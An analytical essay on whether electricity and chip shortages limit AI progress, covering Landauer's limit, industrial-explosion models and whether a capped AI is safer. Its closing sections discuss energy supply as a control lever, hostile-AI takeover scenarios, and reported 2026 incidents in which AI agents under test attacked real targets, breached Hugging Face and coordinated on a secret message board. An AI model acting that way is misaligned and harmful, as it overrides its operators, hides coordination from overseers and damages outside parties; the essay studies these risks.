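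These calculations set the latest date at which growth in power could end, and it could end much earlier. But they allow five more doublings, which would produce a 30 GW site, using more than half the combined average power of all the world's data centres in 2025. Computing could also keep growing for some time after power stops growing, because chips would still be getting more efficient.

### The least energy a computation can use

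The total amount of computation per second is

available power × operations per joule

so its final level depends on how much energy AI can get and how little each operation can use.

Physics sets a minimum for ordinary computers. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release heat of at least

k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

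Chips constantly erase bits. For example, multiplying two 8-bit numbers and keeping an 8-bit answer turns 16 bits into 8, so the original numbers can't be recovered. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a research note for Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) allow 10 erased bits per operation, which covers some intermediate steps. That puts the limit at 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. They estimate that current chips manage about 10¹³, so efficiency could improve roughly three-millionfold, or by 6.5 orders of magnitude.

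Engineers may not get close to Landauer's limit. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that current chip technology can improve only about 200-fold. If chips improved by a third each year, as in the OpenAI figures, they would reach a 200-fold improvement in about 18 years and Landauer's limit in about 52. Improving more than 200-fold would need a different kind of chip, which nobody has yet shown how to build at scale.

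Cooling a computer on Earth lowers this limit but doesn't reduce the total energy needed, because the refrigerator also needs energy. To move heat Q from a computer at temperature T to surroundings at a higher temperature S, even a perfect refrigerator needs work of at least Q × (S/T − 1). Adding the original heat gives a total of Q × S/T. If Q is k × T × ln 2, the T cancels and the total is k × S × ln 2, the same as the computer would have needed without cooling.

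Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. A reversible computer never erases its inputs, so it can run each step backwards and recover much of the energy. It could therefore, in principle, use less energy than the limit, and Davidson and colleagues accept that their ceiling could be too low for this reason.

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which becomes a problem long before chips reach any of these limits. According to the IEA, the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and should rise another fourfold by 2027. A single rack the size of a large refrigerator could then draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Designers pack chips close together so that the chips can exchange data quickly, but this makes them harder to cool. Heat therefore limits how much computing fits in one place, though a company can still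 increase the total by spreading its chips over more buildings, with slower communication between them.

### How far away the ceiling is

Davidson and colleagues also estimate how much the energy supply could grow. When they wrote, data centres used 1% to 1.5% of the world's electricity and AI accounted for 10% to 20% of that, so AI used roughly 0.1% to 0.3% of the total. They assume that its share could rise 100-fold, to between 10% and 30%. They then assume that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy captures today. Multiplying the two gives

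100 × 3,000 = 300,000

or about five orders of magnitude. Solar collectors in space that captured all the sun's output would supply about a billion times more again, which adds nine.

They use these figures as limits on chip production, meaning how many chips the world could power. They combine these limits with separate ones on chip design and software, and measure the total in effective compute.

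| Source of growth | Room left, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | about 13 |
| Chip design, current technology | about 2 |
| Chip design, up to Landauer's limit | about 6 in total |
| Chip production, with energy captured on Earth | about 5 |
| Chip production, with all the sun's energy | about 14 in total |

A software loop alone could therefore produce growth of 13 orders of magnitude. Better chips could raise the total to 19, more chips on Earth to 24, and using all the sun's energy to 33.

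The software figure is the largest of those that don't require going into space, and it has the weakest basis. Like the limit in Forethought's simulation of a software explosion, it comes from a comparison with a person's lifetime of learning. Davidson and colleagues expected training a future model they called GPT-6 to take about 100,000 times as many operations as a brain performs in that lifetime. If the two kinds of operation are equivalent, which they say is only a rough assumption, training could become at least five orders of magnitude more efficient. They add 4 to 12 more for ways to learn more efficiently than people do, and take the middle of the resulting range of 9 to 17. But the existence of the brain is evidence only for the first five, and the rest depend on the belief that learning could be far more efficient than any known example.

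The energy figures are generous too. The world economy uses energy at a rate of around 20 terawatts. Three thousand times that is 60,000 terawatts, about two thirds of all the sunlight that reaches the ground and the sea, which would leave little for plants. A less extreme option is to cover 1% of the Earth's surface, about one and a half times the area of India, with solar panels that convert a fifth of the sunlight. They would supply roughly nine times what the economy uses now. The growth available on Earth would then be 900-fold instead of 300,000-fold, or about three orders of magnitude instead of five. Generating 60,000 terawatts by nuclear fusion would warm the planet by tens of degrees, because fusion would add heat, while most of the sunlight that panels catch would have become heat anyway.

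Some of the assumed growth has also happened already. By July 2026, Epoch AI put AI's power use at tens of gigawatts. If it was 30 GW, AI was already using about 0.8% of the world's electricity, and reaching 30% would take an increase of less than 40-fold.

Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident in it than usual. They also leave out regulation, diminishing returns and other things that could stop progress much sooner. But the conclusion that the ceiling is far away doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If solar power on Earth allows only three orders of magnitude of growth, chip design two and software the five estimated from the brain, effective compute could still grow ten-billion-fold.

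If computing hardware grew 2.5-fold a year, it would take about 28 years to grow by the 11 orders of magnitude that Davidson and colleagues allow for chip design and production on Earth. During most of that time, waits for turbines, power lines and memory would slow growth much more than any law of physics. This is a problem for anyone who relies on Hawkins's argument to rule out a singularity.

### An attempt to rule out runaway growth

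In the preprint *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025), Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari try to base a proof on physical limits. They examine under what conditions AI capability could become infinite by a definite date, and under what conditions measurements of power, cooling and data transfer would be enough to rule this out.

The condition for runaway growth is nearly the same as the threshold in the growth equation, with capability I in place of A and an exponent p in place of E. If p stays above 1, capability becomes infinite within a time of I₀^(1 − p) ÷ (a × (p − 1)), where I₀ is the starting capability and *a* sets the speed of growth.

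For the opposite result, Jafari and colleagues write the fastest possible growth as a product:

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × φ(t)

Here φ(t) is the rate at which the hardware can process information, and Φ(I) is how much a system of capability I gains from each unit of processing. The limit on φ is the lowest of three rates, set by the electricity supply, memory speed, and the speed at which data moves in and out. The electricity rate comes from applying Landauer's limit to the power left after losses in wiring and cooling. If φ stays finite and Φ grows no faster than roughly in proportion to I, capability can't become infinite in finite time.

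Taking the lowest of the three rates is a sensible way to think about bottlenecks, because it shows why a company with plenty of electricity could still be held back by slow memory. But the proof excludes much less than it seems to, because it needs the condition on Φ as well as the limit on hardware, and that condition already excludes most of what people worry about. If each unit of processing becomes more valuable quickly enough, for example if Φ(I) is I^1.5, the equation allows capability to go to infinity on a constant supply of power. The power cap doesn't prevent this, because the feedback comes from using the same power better.

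A simpler argument rules out infinity without any condition on Φ. A machine with finite memory can hold only a finite number of programs, and one of them must be the best, so improvement on that machine has a limit. Neither this argument nor the theorem shows how capable the best program would be or how soon AI would find it.

Landauer's limit is also too loose to be a useful cap, because it would allow a data centre to perform about three million times as many operations as today's chips do with the same electricity. Jafari and colleagues include a factor for how much capability each bit of processing adds, which could make the cap tighter, but nobody has measured that factor.

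They propose a practical test as well. An operator would track how quickly capability rises on a set of benchmarks and check whether the exponent p is above 1. The answer depends on where the capability scale starts. Suppose dI/dt is proportional to I^1.5 and a system scores 10. The measured exponent is 1.5. If the same scale started 5 points higher, the system would score 5, and the exponent at that moment would be

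1.5 × 5 ÷ 10 = 0.75

So the same progress would fail the test on one scale and pass it on the other. Jafari and colleagues state that shifting the scale doesn't affect their results, but for this measurement it does. They fix one scale as standard, but its zero point is the score on a chosen reference date, and an operator who chose another date could get a different answer.

The preprint also describes a case in which capability grows faster than any fixed exponential, yet its theorems classify the case as safe from a singularity. It presents such a result as a way to certify safety, but the result rules out only infinite capability, which physics had already ruled out.

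### What a distant ceiling changes

In the earlier S-shaped example with E at 1.5, a ceiling at 1,000 left most of the explosion intact. More generally, in the growth equation with E above 1, the time needed to reach M times the starting level, as a share of the time to infinity, is

1 − M^(1 − E)

With E at 1.5 and M at 1,000, this is 1 − 1/√1,000, or 97%. If growth begins at a rate that would triple A every year, A reaches the ceiling only three weeks before it would have become infinite.

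The table gives the time needed to reach ceilings at various heights, assuming that growth follows the equation until it hits the ceiling.

| Ceiling, as a multiple of the start | Years with E = 1.5 | Years with E = 1.1 | Years with E = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.76 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| 1 million | 1.82 | 6.8 | 12.6 |
| 10 trillion | 1.82 | 8.6 | 27 |

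The last row uses the 13 orders of magnitude that Davidson and colleagues allow for software. With E at 1.5, that ceiling would cut off only the final 18 seconds before growth reached infinity. No real process would follow the equation that far, since training a model takes weeks, but the example shows that a ceiling can do little when growth accelerates strongly. It matters more when acceleration is weak. With E at 1.1, growth would reach infinity in 9.1 years, and a ceiling at 1,000 would stop it about halfway through that time.

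A limit on speed has a much larger effect. Suppose E is again 1.5, but something, such as the time it takes to run experiments or install new chips, prevents A from growing more than tenfold in a year. Growth accelerates for about the first 11 months and then continues at the maximum rate. A now reaches 1,000 after 3.3 years instead of 1.76, and 10 trillion after 13 years instead of less than two.

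So the resource argument is much stronger as a claim about how fast AI can grow than about how far. Queues for turbines and memory can hold back its growth for years, while the limits Hawkins had in mind are probably too far away to matter until most of the growth has happened. Unlike the laws of physics, the queues can also change, because they depend on how quickly people approve, pay for and build things. AI that could take over some of that work might shorten them.

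## What changes if AI runs the factories

If AI and robots built power plants and chip plants, the number of trained people would no longer limit the supply of electricity and chips. The supply could grow with the number of robots, and factories can make more robots. The limit that electricity and chips place on the speed of AI progress would then rise as production expanded. How much this matters depends on how much of production still needs people and how fast it would run without them.

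### Where the loop still needs people

Each cycle of the production loop starts with mines, which supply iron, copper and other minerals. Smelters and factories turn these into steel, wire, motors and machine tools. Chip plants make processors and memory, and other factories make turbines, solar panels and robots. Construction crews assemble everything into power plants, data centres and more factories. The AI in the data centres then directs the next cycle.

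| Step | What machines already do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Mines | driverless lorries haul ore at some large sites | open new mines, maintain equipment |
| Metals and parts | robot arms weld, cut and cast | set up production lines, handle irregular parts |
| Chip plants | overhead carriers move silicon wafers between machines | install, adjust and repair the machines |
| Power | control systems run plants with small crews | build plants, string power lines |
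| Robots | robots assemble other robots in a few factories | make and fit many of the parts |
| Data centres | software assigns the computing work | build, wire and repair |

Running a plant is easier to automate than building or repairing one, because the same motions repeat in the same place, while every building or repair site is different. Yet growth depends on building and repair. If human crews have to build each new chip plant, the number of plants can grow only as fast as those crews can build, however few people work inside.

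General-purpose robots could fill this gap, but in 2025 the world made very few of them. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, estimate production as follows:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Industrial arm | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drone | 16 million | 2.7 years |
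| Wheeled (mostly vacuum cleaners) | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The humanoid trend is the fastest but the least informative, because most humanoids can't yet do much useful work, so buyers mainly want them for research or marketing. Industrial arms do useful work in large numbers, and their production takes eight years to double.

Denain and Rivière also ask what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough for most manual jobs. A new robot factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. Current production of suitable reducers would supply about 500,000 humanoids a year if none went to other uses. But reducers are far easier to make than chips, and past emergencies suggest that production can speed up. During the Second World War,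 the annual growth of American fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold.

Denain and Rivière think that if the breakthrough came at the end of 2027, the world could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. They assume that people run the expansion, and they leave out robots that build robots, so their estimate covers only the start of the loop.

Economic statistics show little sign that the loop is closing. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) measures what share of the money spent on a product goes to capital, such as machines and buildings, rather than to labour, across the whole supply chain. At 100%, machines would make the product and all its inputs without people. In electronics, the share was flat or falling slightly in July 2026. The highest share in any industry was also flat, and below a peak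 from earlier in the century.

Two of the laboratory's twelve indicators, including capital's share of all income, count as strong evidence of an economic transformation. But the laboratory counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence, and capital's share was rising long before AI could have affected it much.

### How fast capital could copy itself

Suppose that robots do every job. Let K be the stock of machines, buildings and robots, y what each unit of it produces in a year, s the share of output that goes into new capital, and d the share of capital that wears out each year. Then

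dK/dt = (s × y − d) × K

and the stock doubles every ln 2 ÷ (s × y − d) years. For a plausible case, let $100 of capital produce $85 of goods a year, while $6 worth of it wears out.

| Share of output reinvested | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.79 | 11 months |
| 50% | 0.365 | 1.9 years |
| 20% | 0.11 | 6.3 years |
| 7% | about 0 | no growth |

This is the earlier growth equation with E equal to 1. The second factory is no harder to build than the first, so the growth rate stays constant, unlike in the software loop, where ideas get harder to find. The production loop is exactly at the threshold between accelerating and slowing growth. Any steady improvement in technology would make growth accelerate, while any input that gets scarcer would slow it down.

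The first row is close to an estimate based on real industries. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and how much equipment it needs. Binder applies John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. After adding the cost of robots and AI to replace the workers, Binder finds that the economy could double about once a year with 2017 production methods. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

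Today's economy grows much more slowly than one with AI-run factories would, because additional factories would have no workers. People therefore consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital.

The cost of the robots hardly matters in this calculation. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would do about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in six weeks. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, a longer and more technical account, Binder assumes robots and computing are ten times as expensive and still gets a doubling time of just over two years. This test is less severe than it sounds, because he bases the cost of computing on an estimate of how much computing the human brain performs, and the plausible range for that estimate spans a factor of 10,000. In a reply to a reader,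 he accepts that growth would be seriously slowed if AI needed a thousand times as much computing, but he doesn't expect such costs to last.

Raw materials slow the loop but don't stop it, because mining makes up only about 1% of output. Copper is one of the harder cases. Mined ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. In an economy ten times as large, it would contain about 0.15%, close to the point where the copper sits inside ordinary rock and extracting it could take hundreds of times as much energy. Most electrical equipment could use aluminium instead, which is abundant, but the equipment would be somewhat larger. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. Binder estimates that replacing fossil fuels with solar, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

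*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* considers ways to go faster with known technology. For instance, factories could drop equipment needed only for human workers' comfort or safety, or copy the methods of the most productive plants.

All these figures describe an economy that already has the right mix of machines. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder's simulation of the transition assumes that AI can do all human work from the first day. In it, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in the next two. A software explosion would therefore probably end before the production loop could add much to it. The production loop would then determine whether progress stayed on the plateau.

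### An industrial explosion in stages

The change need not wait for robots. Davidson and Hadshar's 2025 essay *The Industrial Explosion*, which Forethought published, describes three stages.

1. AI does the planning and people supply the hands. Davidson and Hadshar argue that better direction of human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the hands. With current technology, the factories could then copy themselves about once a year, and faster as the technology improved.
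3. Very small machines build things almost atom by atom. These might copy themselves in days or weeks.

The evidence is weaker for the third stage, tiny machines, than for the second, robot factories. Binder's more detailed accounting gives almost the same figure for robot factories. The estimate for tiny machines relies mainly on past rates of improvement and on comparisons with living cells, which do copy themselves that quickly, but nobody has built a general-purpose machine of this kind.

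The tenfold gain in the first stage also looks optimistic, since an AI manager can't make concrete set faster or a turbine arrive sooner. But this stage matters most for the resource argument, because it shows that AI could control industry without robots. If managers routinely approve an AI system's plans for what to build and where, AI already largely determines the supply of hardware and power, even though people still do the physical work.

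### Loops that are too weak alone

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research in each field makes research in other fields more productive. They identify two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better software helps design better chips, which run better software. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes faster than exponential if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

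An example with invented numbers shows how weak loops can add up. Suppose a 1% improvement in software leads to another 0.6%, then 0.36%, then 0.22%, until the effect dies away. Suppose also that a 1% improvement in hardware leads to only another 0.4%, so hardware progress dies away even faster.

If a 1% improvement in software produces a further 0.6% in the next round, and a 1% improvement in hardware produces a further 0.4%, progress in each fades on its own. But if a 1% improvement in either also adds 0.5% to the other in the next round, an initial 1% improvement in software leads to software gains of 0.6%, 0.61% and 0.616% in the following rounds. The gains stop shrinking because better software improves hardware, which in turn improves software. In general, two such loops accelerate together if the product of the cross-effects (here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25) is larger than the product of the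 amounts by which each loop's effect on itself falls short of 1 (0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24).

In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, software research becomes fully automated and other sectors only 5% automated, and growth reaches infinity within six years. The more useful finding is that a little automation outside software can be enough to cause this runaway growth. But they describe the simulation as simple, and its starting condition, fully automated software research, had not been met by 2026.

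The economic feedback could also relieve the shortages that hold back the software loop. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, higher output finances more computing power and data collection, two of the inputs most likely to run short. This path is slow. A better algorithm can help the next experiment within days, but the revenue it earns doesn't help until a construction project is finished.

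Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* puts the odds that a loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These are judgements, but the order makes sense, because building more chips runs into diminishing returns much less than looking for new ideas does. Chip production, the loop most likely to accelerate, is also the slowest to get going. A review by Trammell and Korinek similarly finds that, for the economy as a whole, automating production alone would sharply raise growth, while automating research alone might not.

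### Earlier jumps in the growth rate

The economist Robin Hanson argues that growth has jumped this much before. In his 2008 article *Economics of the Singularity*, he divides human history into eras of roughly steady growth. The population, and later the economy, doubled about every 250,000 years among hunters, every 900 years among farmers, and every 15 years since the industrial revolution. Each change of era made growth dozens or hundreds of times faster, and took less time than a single doubling in the era before.

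If another such jump came, Hanson expects the economy to double every week to every month. Dividing 15 years by the size of each of the last two jumps, using his rounded figures, gives three weeks to three months. He thinks machine intelligence is the most likely cause, for much the same reason as Binder. An economy can already make as many machines as people want, but each worker can use only so many, a limit that disappears once factories can produce workers too.

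Two jumps are very little evidence for a third, and the figures for hunters are rough guesses. A doubling time of a month or less also requires machinery that copies itself at least ten times as fast as the industries in Binder's tables could. The history is better evidence that a large jump is possible than it is a guide to the size of the next one. Someone in 1700 who extrapolated the previous thousand years of growth would have been badly wrong.

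### The slowest task

Automation may leave a few essential tasks to people, and those tasks could then hold back everything else. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones make this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, the tasks in an economy are complements. Automation makes some of them very cheap, so people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and growth comes to depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Farming in rich countries, for example, became far more productive and shrank to a tiny part of the economy. In the model, machines can take over a steady share of the remaining tasks every year without growth accelerating. Explosive growth requires machines to take over all or nearly all of the tasks.

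Binder's example of a single step left to people shows roughly how large the effect is. Suppose production involves 20 tasks in fixed proportions, each employing 5 of 100 workers, and robots take over 19 of the tasks. If all 100 people move to the last task, output can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. At one doubling every 1.2 years, this takes just over five years. Output then stops growing until somebody automates part of the last task. To keep doubling output at that rate, the economy would have to halve the human work per unit of output every 1.2 years.

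The figure of 20 is based on the assumption that anyone can learn the last task. If that task were adjusting the optics of a chip-making machine, and only twice as many people could learn it as do it now, growth would stop after one doubling. So how soon the bottleneck matters depends at least as much on how rare the skill is as on how many tasks are left.

Binder replies that a way to automate the last tasks would probably have been found by the time the economy was 20 times as large. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Both replies are plausible, but they assume most of what is in dispute. Aghion and his co-authors don't claim that any particular task will never be automated. But if a task that chip plants or power stations need never is, that would stop the loop rather than just delay it.

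Many of the usual examples are jobs that the production loop doesn't need. People may always want human nurses, singers and judges, which would limit the growth of an economy measured in dollars. Binder therefore measures physical output, which also suits the resource argument better because the cap is on chips and electricity.

### Long waits and scarce machines

Construction time matters more as growth speeds up, because capital that sits on a building site isn't producing anything. If every new piece of capital takes L years to start work, the growth rate g of a fully reinvesting economy satisfies

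g = y × e^(−g × L) − d

With the earlier values of 0.85 for y and 0.06 for d, the results are as follows:

| Wait before new capital starts work | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| none | 0.9 years |
| 6 months | 1.2 years |
| 1 year | 1.5 years |
| 2 years | 1.9 years |
| 5 years | 3.1 years |

Long delivery times would slow growth but couldn't stop it. Even if everything took as long to arrive as a gas turbine does now, the economy would double about every three years, roughly five times as fast as in Hanson's industrial era. Binder's main estimate, a doubling every 1.2 years, assumes that buildings take about six months and equipment takes one month. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, so six months is possible, but most factories take one to two years.

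Some waits would also shrink as AI-run factories built more factories. A turbine takes five years to arrive largely because other customers are ahead in line, and more turbine factories would shorten that wait. But much of the delay in building power lines comes from permits and land disputes, which more robots wouldn't settle.

Specialised machines are a more serious problem. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. It ships a few dozen a year and took about two decades to turn the technology into a product. Readers of Binder's technical account argued that chip production could therefore be the main bottleneck. He replied that chips are a small part of the capital a fast-growing economy needs, and that a sector with long lead times can compensate by expanding earlier. But he acknowledged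 that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector of his tables.

The tables measure machinery in dollars, which is a weakness of the method because a dollar's worth of lithography machines is much harder to double than a dollar's worth of lorries. But one reader pointed out that older kinds of chip don't need these machines and would be much easier to make in large numbers. Such chips could run factories and robots, though they would use more electricity for the same amount of AI. A shortage of lithography machines would then slow the growth of computing more than the growth of industry. The shortage seems unlikely to last for ever, because people invented these machines, and AI that could do everything people do could presumably learn to build them.

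### Who would allow it

Binder discussed his estimates with Moorhouse (2026) in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* A reader who reposted the interview commented that the work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little idea of how likely it is. That seems right, because Binder assumes AI that can do all human work, and even with such AI, somebody has to decide to build the factories. He argues that economists who predict slow growth are really predicting that such AI won't arrive.

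Binder expects competition to be governments' main reason for expanding industry beyond what consumers want. Consumer demand alone might not drive such growth, because people can consume only so much. A reader of the technical account asked who would buy a car every other day. An arms race has no such natural limit. If two countries start out equal and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will have about twice the industrial capacity after two years.

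Regulation could slow the loop. Cunningham and colleagues expect that politics could substantially hold back the use of AI even after the technical conditions for acceleration are in place, and local opposition can already delay a data centre or a power line. Binder doubts that this could stop the loop everywhere, because if one state banned robot factories, its neighbours would build them, and the temptation to follow would grow as the neighbours got richer. This argument works well for ordinary factories but less well for advanced chips, because so few companies and countries can make the chips or the lithography machines that print them. That bottleneck gives a small group of governments something they could withhold, provided that they agree and act before other countries learn to do without it.

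If nobody stops the loop, it runs into energy limits. An economy whose size and energy use doubled every 1.2 years would need nine times today's energy in less than four years, which is as much as solar panels on 1% of the Earth's surface could supply. If it doubled every two years, it would take a little over six. Even the far more generous ceiling of 3,000 times today's energy would last only about 14 years at the faster rate. AI-run factories could lift the cap on the speed of growth, but they would reach the cap on its final level within years or decades unless they found energy beyond the Earth.

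## Whether a capped system is a less dangerous one

Suppose that nobody builds AI-run factories, and that shortages of electricity and chips stop AI from improving any further. The danger could still be large at that point, even if the resource argument is right that it would stop growing.

### The missing premise

Written out in full, the step from a cap to safety has three lines:

1. Electricity and chips limit how capable AI can become.
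2. Every level of capability at which AI could do great harm lies above that limit.
3. So AI can't do great harm while the limit holds.

The facts about turbines, memory and heat support line 1 but are irrelevant to line 2. The level at which AI becomes dangerous depends on how well people protect their computers, power grids and laboratories, and on what they allow AI to do. AI may reach that level before it reaches the limits of its hardware. If the physical ceiling is as far away as Davidson and colleagues estimate, line 2 would require AI to stay harmless through many orders of magnitude of growth.

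A limit on the speed of AI progress supports a weaker argument with a more plausible premise, that people can strengthen their defences at least as fast as AI improves. The harm AI could do would then stay small, even if AI could eventually reach any level of capability. This argument fits the shortages of 2026 better, but it depends on people using the extra time.

Danger can also accumulate after AI stops improving. If AI levelled off at a point where the chance of a catastrophe was 1% a year, the chance over 50 years would be about 40%. If defenders managed to cut the yearly chance by a tenth every year, the total would stay below 10% however long AI stayed at that level. Defence would be easier once AI's abilities stopped changing, but defenders would still have to reduce the risk themselves.

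### Power and chips as a safeguard

The best case for thinking a capped system is less dangerous is that AI depends on people. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, published a version of this argument, in which an AI system that killed all humans would also destroy itself, because people run the power plants, replace the parts that break and make the replacements. AI chips last only about five to seven years, and the supply chain for new ones is among the most complicated in the world. Only a few companies can do each step, and much of the necessary knowledge is in the heads of their staff. An AI system whose goals required it to keep running would therefore have a reason to keep those people alive and at work.

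*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* adds that the dependence is unequal, since people can live through a power cut that would shut down a data centre. An AI system that tried to build robots to replace its human suppliers would also take a risk, because people would see the robots and could attack them before they were ready.

Cutting off electricity works much faster than cutting off chips. Because the world's AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, roughly 70% of it is less than a year old. If chips last at least five years, most of today's computing power would still be available four years after the last chip was sold. A chip embargo would quickly stop AI from growing, but it would do little to reduce the AI that people can already run.

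The argument from dependence also covers only some kinds of harm. An AI system that needs the grid has a reason not to destroy it, but stealing money or shutting down a hospital wouldn't threaten its power supply. A person who uses AI to cause a blackout may not care what happens to the AI afterwards. A hostile AI system also wouldn't need its own chip plants before it acted if it could probably build them before its existing chips wore out. People would attack a robot workforce only if they thought it was hostile. More likely, companies would build the production loop openly because they expected to profit from it.

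To switch AI off, people have to notice the problem, know which machines to stop and accept the disruption. That disruption grows as banks and hospitals come to rely on AI services. The problem could also become harder to notice, because the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that some of the capabilities AI would need to evade human control are improving.

*There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* makes the more modest proposal of using the energy supply as an extra layer of monitoring and control. The main advantage of this layer is that it would fail for different reasons from the others. For example, smugglers might get round a ban on chip exports, but a large data centre would still need permits and a great deal of electricity. Off-grid generation would weaken this layer, and many American developers are planning their own gas plants. People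 could still shut those plants down, since they need fuel and crews, but the owner would have more control over that decision and the grid operator less.

The other benefit of a cap is that it leaves more time for oversight. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's policy on severe risks, sets a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. AI could reach it by cutting the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for example to four weeks, and keeping this up for several months. OpenAI worries that new risks could then appear faster than its oversight could find them. Two weeks of extra safety testing would take up half of a four-week generation, compared with a tenth of a generation at the 2024 pace.

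Small differences in the speed of AI progress matter a lot when defences take years to improve. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking task AI could complete was doubling every 8 months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the institute's February 2026 estimate as 4.7 months. Suppose an electricity company needs three years to replace its vulnerable equipment. In that time, the tasks AI could complete would become about 23 times as long at the slower rate and about 200 times as long at the faster one. The institute warns that its trend is not a forecast, but the comparison shows why a cap on speed is worth having even if it stops nothing permanently.

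### Harm on existing hardware

The case against the inference is that harm depends on how capable AI is relative to the defences it meets, and on what it has access to. An AI system that gets no more capable can still become more dangerous if those defences weaken or it is given more access.

OpenAI's framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Neither condition includes the model's electricity use or the number of chips it runs on.

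Existing chips can also run AIs in very large numbers. Chan and colleagues roughly estimate that OpenAI's chips could run 20 million AI researchers. If one in a thousand of them worked on breaking into computers instead, and each was as good as a competent professional, they would do the work of 20,000 people. Such a group could do a lot of damage without being superintelligent.

The software loop could make this worse even if it soon stalled. A narrow acceleration would favour tasks whose results are easy to check, such as many kinds of hacking, where a program can test whether an attack worked. A loop that ran out of data or experiments might therefore leave AI excellent at hacking but still mediocre at work such as running a company. Cunningham and colleagues say that even a temporary self-sustaining acceleration would be notable.

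### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models when some of them attacked real targets. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reports that they compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and most of the activity came from one internal model that OpenAI had never meant to release.

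METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, analysed the attack at OpenAI's request. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their 91-page analysis focuses on how the agents used a secret message board to work together. OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so it is not an independent check on what the company knew in the months before.

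Shortages of memory and turbines were already slowing the growth of AI at the time, but they did not prevent the breach. It is also unclear whether slower growth would have helped, because OpenAI already had some of the time that a cap on speed is supposed to provide and did not use it well enough. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them.

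Anthropic's Mythos 5 did this too. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* describes 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during tests at the AI Security Institute, some of them against real people and organisations. The institute knew of no real-world harm as a result.

Shortly after the breach, OpenAI's concern shifted to a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra the first model to reach that level. In tests led by experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*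 (2026) lists the breach and Astra's early results among OpenAI's reasons for slowing down.

According to OpenAI, such a model could cause severe harm if people misused it or if it took harmful actions that nobody had authorised. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would have to catch the remaining 8.5%.

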